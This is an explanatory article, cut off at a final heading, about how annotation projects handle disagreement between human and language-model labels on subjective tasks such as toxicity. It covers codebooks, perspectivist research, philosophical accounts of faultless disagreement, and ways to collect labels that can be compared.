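# Handling irreconcilable disagreement between human and model readings of subjective annotation tasks

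## What human–model disagreement over subjective labels is

Annotation means assigning labels from a fixed scheme to items such as comments, sentences or conversation turns. Researchers use the labels to study large bodies of text, platforms use them to moderate posts, and developers use them to train and test AI systems. Language models do a growing share of this work. A model and a person given the same text and set of labels often choose differently, and on many tasks it is hard to say which of them, if either, has made a mistake.

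The comment "you are awful at this", an example from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), may count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player. In a hate speech task it does not count as hate speech, because it attacks nobody for belonging to a protected group. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the research paper behind the example, by the same three authors, includes the definitions given to models. The definition for GameTox, a collection of gaming chat messages, covers insults to another player that have nothing to do with identity. The definition for a collection of Twitter posts limits hate speech to attacks on a group over attributes such as race, religion or disability, and expressly excludes ordinary insults.

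Suppose a person labels the comment toxic and a language model labels it not toxic. The *codebook* is the set of written definitions and rules that tell annotators when each label applies. If the person had the gaming codebook and the model had the hate speech one, both labels are correct and there is no disagreement to resolve. The case is harder when both had the same codebook.

Most projects want one *gold label* per item, which they treat as correct and usually get from a majority vote or an expert. When labels conflict, projects use *adjudication* to replace them with one final label through discussion, an expert ruling or a vote. A *model annotator* is a language model that assigns labels in place of people or alongside them, and it is called a *judge* when it rates another model's output. Toxicity labelling is a *subjective task* because careful annotators with the same codebook can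 defensibly choose different labels. Each project decides how much of that freedom it wants. Descriptive labelling invites annotators' own judgements, while prescriptive labelling holds them to one standard.

### Four explanations for a split label

The person and the model may have disagreed about "you are awful at this" for any of four reasons, and each suggests a different result when they label the comment again.

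| Explanation | What happened | What a second round should show |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The person clicked the wrong button, or the model skipped the rule on insults | The side that slipped changes its label, with the codebook and context as they were |
| An unclear instruction | The codebook has no rule for insults about skill | A rule on such insults brings the two labels together, and brings people into line with one another |
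| Missing context | The speaker was teasing a friend, and the annotators saw one line of chat | Both sides settle on the same label once they have the whole exchange |
| Two valid readings | Both sides have the rule and the exchange; one label treats the line as banter, the other as an attack | The split stays, and it comes back when new annotators label the comment |

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that is surely carelessness, but some may come from the *forced choice* that many projects impose, an instruction to pick exactly one label even when several seem reasonable. An annotator who would accept either label may pick "toxic" on Monday and "not toxic" on Thursday, although their *response set*, all the labels they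 consider reasonable, has not changed. Models pose the opposite problem because researchers often run them with the randomness turned down, as Casanova and his co-authors did, and a model in that setting tends to repeat its label whether the label is right or wrong.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) directly tested the effect of unclear instructions in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They labelled 100 texts from a political science study for whether each concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement with one another was about 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and their agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the human labels, several reaching between 0.54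 and 0.64, but two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

So much of the original disagreement on that task came from the codebook. But this is only one task, and the same three people labelled the same texts twice. Higher agreement also does not prove that the new labels are better. A rule that every insult about skill is toxic would settle the disagreement over "you are awful at this", but annotators who read it as banter would have to apply a label they think is wrong.

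Context can also change labels, though not necessarily in the same way for every annotator. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which annotators judged possible hate speech differently once they knew the writer's probable race or variety of English.

### How disagreement among people came to count as information

That experiment belongs to a line of work that predates annotation by language models and concerns only human annotators. For a long time, the standard practice was to treat disagreement among them as noise, reduce it with training and guidelines, and settle the rest by vote.

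Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against that practice with examples from medical text, where annotators named the relation that a sentence expresses between two terms. Annotators all agreed on a sentence that presented antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about another, which said that DDT was used in the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce, to control the insects that carry typhus. It takes a fairly deep reading to conclude from that sentence that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty treated the disagreement as a measure of how clearly the sentence expresses the relation, information that a single gold label would have discarded.

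They also doubted that detailed guidelines help. An earlier project had a rule that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital had to count as locating her in the capital. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree, and the agreement says little about the sentence. (Aroyo and Welty's broader thesis, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, goes a good deal further than their medical sentences require.)

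Some disagreements between annotators remain even when many people judge each item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed pairs of sentences to 50 people each and asked them to rate, with a slider, how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After discarding unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the judgements on a pair should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. They fitted two models to part of the judgements, one with a single curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten judgements they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the flexible model found a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back judgements.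 In one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs did show one consensus answer, so people overstate the result when they cite it as proof that ground truth does not exist.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then varied the context, asking people to judge matched items as single words, as sentences, or with a full paragraph. The variance of the judgements rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They suggest that people share default readings of bare words, and that a paragraph gives them more material from which to draw different inferences. They call the result exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Tiredness should scatter judgements rather than split them into clusters, but clustering increased only from words to sentences and stayed level with the full paragraph. The finding is a reason for annotation projects to use the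 table above with caution, since a disagreement that survives or grows with extra context may come from a second reading that the context brought out.

By 2021 researchers had turned to what projects should do about disagreement. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traced disagreement to the annotator, the item and the circumstances at the time, and opposed proposals to test systems only on items that annotators find easy to agree about. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) set out what is now called *perspectivism*, the view that projects should keep and use differing labels instead of merging them into one truth. In the weak form, a project gathers many labels for each item but may still reduce them to one. In the strong form, it keeps them all through training and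 evaluation, for example as a *soft label*, the distribution of annotators' choices for an item, such as 60% toxic and 40% not.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term *human label variation*, which remains in use. It means differences between human labels that reflect plausible readings rather than mistakes such as attention slips. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and gave "Is this comment toxic?" as a question for which a single true answer often makes no sense. Plank noted that telling a slip from a plausible reading in an actual dataset was still an open problem.

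### When one of the annotators is a model

None of this automatically protects a model's label, because part of the reason to keep a dissenting person's label is who the person is. As Fleisig and colleagues observe, an annotator far from the average may belong to an affected community and know more about the item than the majority does, in which case the average is suspect. A model belongs to no community whose readings the project set out to record. Its label comes from its training and its prompt, and the notion of toxicity it picked up in training may not match the codebook. Casanova and colleagues gave nine models, most of them now dated, better instructions or examples, which corrected only 34.8% of the labels the models had got wrong without them. "Wrong" here means different from the dataset's label, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but the low figure still suggests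 that a model doesn't simply follow the codebook.

Nakamura and colleagues argue for taking the model's side of a disagreement seriously. They point out that a mismatch with a human label cannot by itself show whether the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the rule allow several defensible answers. Researchers used to count any mismatch between text-analysis software and human coders as the software's error, which was reasonable for programs that counted words but is less so for a model that takes the whole codebook as input. The study's evidence comes from 14 classification tasks, each with 100 texts, which 13 models and the three authors labelled from identical codebooks. Nakamura and colleagues set one person's labels aside and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks where people were more consistent, the models matched the person set aside about 89% of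 the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when they did not. The models also disagreed with each other far more on texts that the people labelled differently.

This is good evidence that people and models find the same texts hard. It is weaker evidence that the model's answer to any particular hard text is defensible, because we would also expect plain errors on hard texts. The human benchmark was also low, since the three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. This was meant to keep them from having information the models lacked.

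Models and people can also give similar ratings for different reasons. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), GPT-5 rated how subjective texts were, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.593 and 0.798, about as well as the human ratings correlated with one another. Yet GPT-5's ratings depended more on a text's content and less on its tone than people's did, and they were higher for texts with quotations, such as news stories. A more capable model will not necessarily reproduce the spread of human opinion either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared 60 experimental set-ups on three tasks and found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers became worse at predicting how annotators disagree.

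### What makes a disagreement irreconcilable

An *irreconcilable disagreement* is one that remains after a project has corrected careless errors, clarified the instructions, given both sides the same context and compared their reasons. Plank uses similar terms for disagreements between people, as do Basile and his co-authors. Here the term also covers disagreements between people and a model, where comparing reasons matters more.

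Suppose the project in the game example now has a rule that insults about skill are toxic unless they are friendly teasing, and both the person and the model have the full chat. The person still labels "you are awful at this" toxic and points out that the target stopped replying, while the model labels it non-toxic. If the model's explanation refers to the joke that came just before, both labels are based on the rule and the transcript, and the disagreement may well be irreconcilable. If the explanation is that the comment attacks no protected group, the model has wrongly applied a hate speech definition to a gaming task, even if it repeats the answer every time. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that a disagreement is irreconcilable, and any such conclusion is provisional because a better rule or a missing piece of the chat may yet turn up.

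How a project handles such cases can determine the results it publishes, because developers report how toxic or helpful an AI system is largely from other models' labels. For toxicity, they long used Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that it was the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used it.

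Language models are now often used as judges, and their labels can shift with the wording of the prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and had one judge model label every answer harmful or not harmful under 12 differently worded prompts. All 12 contained the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, even though the answers were the same. The safest and least safe models kept their places in the ranking, but some in the middle swapped.

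Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment cannot show which prompt came closest to the truth. The harmful share varied far more between prompts on copyright requests (39.6 points) than on misinformation, the next most sensitive category (5.4 points). Zhang thinks the likely reason is that people can reasonably dispute whether an answer that paraphrases a copyrighted text does any harm.

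## Deciding what the label is meant to record

Zhang could not have determined from human labels alone which of the 12 judge prompts was right. Suppose 100 people read an answer that paraphrases a copyrighted text, and 60 called it harmful while a judge model called it "not harmful". If the label records what most people think, the model was wrong. If it records whether the answer meets the definition of harm in the prompt, the 60 people may have been wrong, because a definition can exclude things that most people dislike. If it records every view a reasonable reader could take, the model and the 60 people each gave one reasonable reading and omitted the other.

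So nobody can call a label a mistake until the project has said what a correct label would be correct about.

### Three possible targets

A label can record what a specified population would say about an item, whether a written definition applies to the item, or which readings the text supports. Whether the label is correct can depend on which of these it is meant to record.

| Target | A human label is wrong when | A model label is wrong when |
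|---|---|---|
| Population: what would this group say? | The annotator slipped, so the label does not express their own view | It differs from what the group says, however sensible the reasoning |
| Definition: does this rule apply? | The annotator missed the rule or put a personal view in its place | The model missed the rule or put another definition in its place |
| Readings: what can this text mean? | It omits a reading the text supports or includes one the text rules out | The same |

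Only the population target treats people and models differently. Suppose the population is regular players of the game, and 70 out of 100 call the comment "you are awful at this" toxic. The other 30 are not wrong, because the project asked for their view and they gave it. A model might label the comment non-toxic, citing the joke just before it. That is the same sensible reading those 30 players had, but the model's label is wrong because it is meant to predict what most players would say. If the project wants the whole spread of opinion, the model has to estimate a split close to 70/30 instead of giving a single label.

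Human labels can misrepresent a population even when every annotator was careful. Fleisig and colleagues point out that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, are younger and more often white than the US population, and that a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset. A model whose labels differ from the human ones might be closer to the population's views, but confirming this would require a better sample.

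Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, used a population's judgments to choose between two models. A technology company wanted a filter to keep controversial questions away from a chatbot feature for business use. On 7,795 questions, the two candidate filters agreed barely more than expected by chance (0.09), and one flagged 988 questions that the other let through. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of those questions and surveyed 80 people with a profile similar to the feature's users. Each person judged whether answering each of ten questions required a subjective or value-based response. They mostly said yes, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

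That is a reasonable way to settle a dispute about users' judgements, but the survey question differed slightly from the company's question. A user can agree that a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it. The users also agreed with one another only weakly (0.21). They mostly thought that a smaller cluster of questions did not call for an opinion, and the lenient filter had matched their judgements better on those.

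Under the definition target, the label does not depend on how many people find the comment toxic. If the codebook says that insults about skill are toxic, an annotator has to label such a comment toxic even if they find it harmless. People find this difficult. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which annotators were less willing to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. A project that collects labels for the features and then treats them as judgements of rule-breaking will therefore be stricter than its annotators.

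Definitions also leave gaps. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model judge to classify how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On what became of the disputed claim, the judge's agreement with an expert was 0.52 over 320 responses. A second expert, who labelled 100 of those responses from the same codebook, agreed with the first at 0.54. When two experts agree no better than that, a mismatch with one of them is poor evidence that the model misapplied the codebook. (The similar scores do not show that the model and the second expert departed from the first on the same responses.)

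The readings target suits research on interpretation itself. If the exchange supports reading the game comment as either an attack or banter, the correct label would be a response set containing both "toxic" and "not toxic", regardless of how many people would choose each reading. But someone checking such labels needs to know what the annotator was looking at. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, accepts that several answers could be plausible, but reports that the labels were hard to assess without knowing which words the annotators had focused on. It recommends that annotators mark the expression behind each label, and that guidelines state whether implicit evaluation counts, explicit evaluation, or both.

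### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

The terms descriptive and prescriptive annotation come from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, a project encourages annotators to use their own judgement, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, the project discourages personal judgement and has annotators apply one belief set out in its guidelines. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer building a filter to enforce a platform's policy needs prescriptive ones.

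Röttger and colleagues do not think either approach is better in general. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between them, because the labels then neither show what a population believes nor follow one rule consistently.

Descriptive labels show which items people disagree on and how their disagreements relate to their backgrounds. Developers can train a model on them without merging them first, or use them to estimate how acceptable its output would be to different users. These labels have the same difficulties as any survey. Representing a population's view of even one post can take dozens or hundreds of annotators, and one toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators but only 15 examples. A real difference in belief can look the same as a careless click, and agreement scores can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the labels.

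In a prescriptive project, disagreement is a reason to act, because either annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the chosen belief and object to it. But someone has to choose that belief, perhaps without consulting the people it affects most, and no guidelines cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. Experts may disagree even in criminal law, which *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) treats as the most prescriptive setting.

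To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
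| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement among several annotators for chance. The descriptive group's kappa and its 74% agreement together imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because most labels fell on one side. The group's agreement was therefore only about seven percentage points above chance.

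The control group is the most instructive part of the design because its members agreed no better than people who were reporting their feelings, even though they had the prescriptive question and a definition. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. So a team can think its annotators applied a definition when they mostly gave their opinions. If the team then gives a model the same short definition and scores the model against those labels, it is treating personal views as the correct answers to a question about a rule.

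The experiment used one set of posts, one set of guidelines and only human annotators. It shows that detailed guidelines can increase agreement among people, but not that these guidelines defined hate speech correctly.

Descriptive annotation fits the population target and prescriptive annotation fits the definition target, but the readings target doesn't quite fit either. Descriptive annotators report only their own reading, but the readings target also requires them to report readings they would not choose. Pooling many descriptive labels gives a rough list of readings, but the list will include some mistakes and miss any reading that nobody in the sample preferred.

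### How much a task leaves to the reader

Röttger and colleagues treat subjectivity as something for a project to manage, while Kraus and Kroll start from the task, which they place on a three-level scale that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein proposed in 1999. *Manifest content* is on the surface of the text, such as how often the name Susan appears, and disagreement about it probably means someone miscounted. Guidelines can define *latent pattern content* well, but some reasonable disagreement remains, for example when a picture is ambiguous. *Latent projective content* requires annotators to draw on their own background and beliefs, as they do when they identify sexist language. Kraus and Kroll want projects to remove as much carelessness and confusion as they can, then keep the disagreement that remains at both latent levels.

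They also warn against defining such concepts too tightly, and retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused so much on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

I think the warning may be compatible with the hate speech experiment if the UCLA labels had a different purpose. The two seem to conflict because detailed guidelines in the experiment raised agreement to 0.78 on a topic that surely belongs at the projective end.

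The labels failed to record what viewers consider violent, but a broadcaster with a rule about physical harm on screen might have found them correct. The level depends on the question as well as the topic. A task is projective if it asks whether a post feels hateful, but closer to the latent pattern level if it asks whether the same post meets a list of criteria.

Readers can also differ over an item for different reasons. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where the reader lacks information needed to judge the item, from *polyphony*, where several perspectives on it are valid. A threat to "take this bitch out" is ambiguous because the speaker may mean a woman or a dog. A slur that its targets have reclaimed is ambiguous until the reader knows who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is clear, but readers differ over whether boomers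 can be targets of hate speech. Some items have both features. "Wow, they are such a great community" may or may not be sarcastic, and readers who agree that it is sarcastic may still differ over how serious an insult it is.

More facts about the speaker and setting can resolve ambiguity but not polyphony, which comes from the readers' standards. If a person and a model disagree about the boomers sentence, showing them both the rest of the conversation probably won't help. Under the definition target, a codebook that lists the protected groups would settle the disagreement. Under the population target, the disagreement doesn't need to be settled because the aim is to count opinions.

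Khurana and colleagues build on this distinction to propose seven desiderata, or requirements, for models that handle subjective input. A model should:

1. recognise when an input is subjective;
2. recognise whether it is ambiguous, polyphonic or both;
3. recognise why;
4. predict people's judgements accurately;
5. match how common each opinion is;
6. represent all perspectives, including those of minorities;
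7. express them without spoiling the user's experience.

They then checked 64 papers against the list. Most tested prediction, but only one directly tested whether a model recognises the reason for subjectivity. None explicitly tested whether a model recognises the type of subjectivity, and none looked at how to express subjectivity to users. The counts are rough because a single author classified each paper, after joint practice on about a tenth of them. Still, a model can predict a 60/40 split for the wrong reason, and most of these evaluations would not have caught that.

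The fifth and sixth requirements also suit different targets. The population target rewards matching frequencies, so ignoring a reading that 2% of people hold barely lowers a model's score. Omitting that reading is an error under the readings target if the text supports it.

### Whether opposite labels can both be right

Suppose both annotators have the whole chat, no rule covers the case, and one labels the comment toxic while the other labels it non-toxic. Philosophers have asked whether both sides of such a dispute can be right, mostly using examples about taste. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Two people who know the work of Matisse and Picasso well but disagree about which is the better artist seem to fit this definition.

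There is a short argument that when two readers disagree about whether a comment is toxic, one of them must be mistaken. The comment is either toxic or not, so one of them believes something false, and believing something false is a mistake.

Realists accept that someone is wrong in a dispute about taste, even if nobody can ever find out who. Kölbel objects that this view makes it hard to explain why people treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty so differently from one about how many people are in the room.

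*Contextualists* say that the two sides do not contradict each other, because "toxic" means something like "toxic by my standards". Each annotator therefore makes a different claim, and both claims can be true. MacFarlane (2006) replies in *Relativism and Disagreement* that this leaves no disagreement between them. Two people are not disagreeing when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John", but people who argue about food or jokes think they are disagreeing.

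*Relativists* try to preserve the disagreement by holding that both annotators are judging the same claim, which can be true relative to one standard and false relative to another. Kölbel therefore changes the last step of the argument, defining a mistake as believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. MacFarlane makes a claim's accuracy depend on who is assessing it. He called fish sticks delicious when he was ten, but as an adult he no longer likes them and disagrees with his younger self.

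The practical difference, according to MacFarlane's *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, a summary of a 2014 book, is when people must take back what they said. Someone whose tastes change would have to retract an earlier claim, even though it was proper at the time. Ninan, in *Review of Assessment Sensitivity*, asks why they should have to. Someone who heard "chili is tasty" learned that the speaker liked chili then, which is still true, so the claim has misled nobody. Kölbel, reviewing *Assessment Sensitivity* in 2015, suggests that an ordinary duty to make clear that one no longer stands by a claim may explain the intuition that the speaker must retract it.

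An annotation project can avoid much of this by wording its question carefully. "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" is in effect the contextualist's version, and one annotator's yes is compatible with another's no. If an annotator's feelings change a year later, the old label still accurately records what they felt. But if the labels apply a codebook and the project revises it, the project has to check the old labels again before it can present them as applications of the new codebook.

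The bare question "Is this toxic?" causes trouble because it leaves open whose standard counts. Barker argues in *Negotiating Taste* that whether a dispute about taste is faultless depends partly on the conversation that came before it, and that this does not require truth to be relative. A codebook can play a similar role, since people can be at fault once it has set a standard. Projects also can't identify the risky questions by their vocabulary. Davies (2021) argues in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism* that faultless disagreement does not depend on special words such as "tasty".

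### Whether a model can have a reading of its own

These philosophers were writing about disagreement between people. A model's dissent might still deserve the same respect as a person's if its label is stable, if it can give reasons for the label, and if other people accept the reading.

Models can label items consistently. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a small astronomy pilot, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from abstracts and agreed at only 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different companies, agreed at 0.60 and gave identical labels to 67 of the 90, so their labels were far from random. But models trained on much of the same text may share the same mistake, and no model in the pilot agreed with a human well enough to count as reliable. The low human agreement also suggests that the categories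 were poorly defined, and the researchers recommend fewer labels and criteria that annotators can check.

The reasons a model gives for a label are better evidence than the label's stability. For example, a model may point out that a joke came just before "you are awful at this" and that the codebook has an exception for friendly teasing. This explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the label, but that matters less than it seems for the definition and readings targets, because anyone can judge the argument by checking the transcript for the joke and the codebook for the exception.

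Endorsement by people is stronger still, ideally from people who do not know a model produced the reading. If annotators who had not thought of the banter reading accept it once they see it, the project has good grounds to keep it. The reading then seems to count because people hold it, not because the model suggested it, but the suggestion can still be useful. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where models disagreed strongly with one another. Disagreement among models can therefore help a project find contestable texts.

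The main argument against the model is that it belongs to no population whose judgement defines the label, so its dissent, unlike a player's, adds nothing to the count. Kölbel's account suggests a deeper version of this objection. On that account, people's perspectives depend partly on their own responses, so someone who reacts badly to anchovies cannot correctly judge them tasty. It is hard to say what would take the place of those responses when a model judges an insult. The objection is decisive under the population target. It is much weaker under the other two, because whether an exception for teasing covers the comment does not depend on who noticed the exception.

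Critics can also object that a model's standards are opaque. Its default notion of toxicity may differ from the codebook's, and a project cannot interview it about its background or recruit more annotators like it. Human standards can be opaque too, as the researchers studying evaluative language found with their own annotators. Asking both humans and models to mark the words and cite the rule behind each label makes that label easier to check, but it does not reveal the standard a model will apply to the next item.

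A model's dissent can therefore be a forecast of what people would say, an argument about a rule, or a proposed reading for people to check, but none of these gives the model a vote on the label. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gave models votes when it re-examined labels in tests of whether AI systems can detect made-up content. Two human adjudicators discussed the items, and where they could not agree, the final label was the majority among five: the dataset's label, one from each adjudicator and one from each of two models. With only two possible labels, adjudicators who disagree cancel each other out, so the models decide the result whenever the two models agree. The paper then evaluated the same models against the final labels.

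## Collecting human and model labels that can be compared

Labels that models have voted on are no longer an independent test of those models. Models can also influence labels earlier, for instance when annotators see a model's suggestion before they choose. Other collection decisions permanently lose information. If a project collects one label per person and one per model, researchers can see that the human and model labels differ on "you are awful at this", but they have little evidence about why.

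| What to collect | What it helps a project find out later |
|---|---|
| Labels from the same codebook, context and question | Whether the two sides read the item differently or had different materials |
| People's labels from before they see the model's | Whether people and the model reached a label independently |
| Labels from several people per item | Whether the model differs from nearly everyone or sides with a minority |
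| All the labels a person finds reasonable | Whether people who chose opposite labels would accept each other's |
| Repeated runs of the model | Whether the model's label is stable |
| Reasons for labels | Whether someone skipped a rule, lacked a fact or applied another concept |
| Annotators' relevant attributes | Whether a minority label is concentrated in one group |

### The same instructions, context and question

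Researchers often compare a new model with human labels that others collected years earlier, and the model may not get the instructions those annotators had. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares a judge model's scores for 1,600 summaries with human ratings from SummEval, a standard collection for testing summarisation. The scores correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The judge's scores were the same in both comparisons, so neither correlation describes the judge alone. The paper rejects the conclusion that the crowdworkers did poor work, because their ratings were consistent, whatever they measured.

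The judge in that study used different criteria from the annotators, and the paper acknowledges that using the annotators' instructions would have made a stricter test. A project can avoid this problem by freezing one version of the codebook and giving the model exactly that text. If developers also want to try a prompt tuned for the model, they can save its labels as a separate run and compare the two runs to see how much the tuning changed the labels.

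The model also needs the same context as the human annotators. If they see "you are awful at this" in a chat window with names, emojis and the ten messages before it, the model should get all of that. Annotators may also have had a training session or asked the project manager about hard cases, and that guidance is in effect part of the codebook. If the model doesn't get it too, a mismatch may only mean that the model was missing a rule.

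The form of the question can matter as much as the instructions. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course judge 720 conversations, each with two possible AI responses. In one round, the annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. In another, they chose the better response and said how much better it was. Each conversation had the same two annotators in both rounds.

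Overall agreement was similar for ratings (0.48) and preferences (0.43), but the disagreements fell on different items. The amount of disagreement on an item correlated at only 0.2 between the two formats, and the overlap between each format's most disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference implied by a person's two ratings also matched the one they stated directly in only 60% of cases.

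Two labels per item give a noisy measure of disagreement, so the correlation would probably have been well below 1 even if the annotators had used the same format twice. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, so annotators could weigh helpfulness in one round and harmlessness in the other. Still, the result is a good reason not to compare a model's 1-to-5 scores with people's choices between pairs. It also suggests that annotation teams should be slow to call an item inherently ambiguous after asking about it in only one way.

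### People's labels before the model's

Many teams have a model label everything and then ask people to check its work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of this practice in a preregistered experiment that collected 7,000 annotations from 350 crowdworkers.

The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community resources during the pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and annotators could apply several to one excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the excerpt. Other groups also saw labels from GPT-4, which the interface presented as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI" or as highlighted answers.

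The majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% in the control group and by 81% to 87% in the groups that saw suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. Unanimous support rose from 8% in the control group to 38% when the interface highlighted the model's answers.

Annotators spent about 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their work but did no better or worse on questions testing their understanding of the task.

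Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was a rare motive for vaccine decisions in the control group's labels, appearing 4 times, but it appeared 19 times in the labels from people who had seen suggestions.

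Some of the extra labels may have been improvements. Annotators can easily overlook one of 20 labels, and a suggestion can remind them of one they would have chosen anyway. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it cannot separate useful reminders from deference to the model. GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from another company, better (0.62) than either model's labels matched the control group's. The two models may have applied the labels in a similar way that differed from how people applied them. Domain experts might also resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do, but the experiment did not test this.

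Which explanation is right doesn't much matter when comparing people with models. If people have seen the model's answer, neither their labels nor their high agreement with each other is independent evidence, whether about that answer or about the clarity of the codebook. A project can still show people the model's reading if it records their own label first and saves any revised label separately.

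The experiment also weakens one of the better arguments for keeping a model's reading, that people accept it once they see it. If annotators accept most of a model's suggestions, their acceptance of the banter reading of "you are awful at this" is weaker evidence for that reading than it seems. A project can test this by showing a second group an equally well-written case for the opposite label. If each group accepts whichever case it sees, the annotators are easy to persuade, and their agreement is little help in deciding how to label the comment.

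### Several people for each item

Suppose again that 70% of regular players would call the comment toxic, and that the project wants the majority view. If it asks one player at random, it gets the wrong answer 30% of the time. If it asks five and takes a vote, it gets a non-toxic majority about 16% of the time, so a model that correctly predicted what most players think would be marked wrong on roughly one in six items like this one. With 25 players, the vote is wrong less than 2% of the time.

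Five labels also don't reliably show how divided people are. On the same item, all five players would say "toxic" about 17% of the time, even though almost a third of the population disagrees. A model that labels the comment non-toxic would then appear to contradict everyone. Few projects can afford to have 25 people label every item, but many could have five people label everything and 20 more label a random sample. The sample would show how often a unanimous vote of five hides disagreement in the population.

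Labels from several new annotators can also show that a gold label was only one of the acceptable choices. *SciChartAlign* (2026), a dataset that matches scientific charts with the messages they convey, had outside evaluators choose among candidate charts. Their agreement was 0.70 with one another but only 0.51 with the dataset's label. The paper concludes that the evaluators shared a stable standard and that the dataset's label was one admissible choice under it. A model that chose as the evaluators did would have seemed to make many mistakes if it had been compared only with the original label.

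Projects often save money by collecting extra labels only where the model and the first human label differ. This is a sensible way to learn more about those items, but it distorts any estimate of the model's accuracy. Extra labels on disputed items can move the human label towards the model's, while nobody checks the items on which a person and the model made the same mistake. Projects should therefore also relabel a random sample of the items on which the two agreed, without telling annotators which items were disputed.

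### What a forced choice hides

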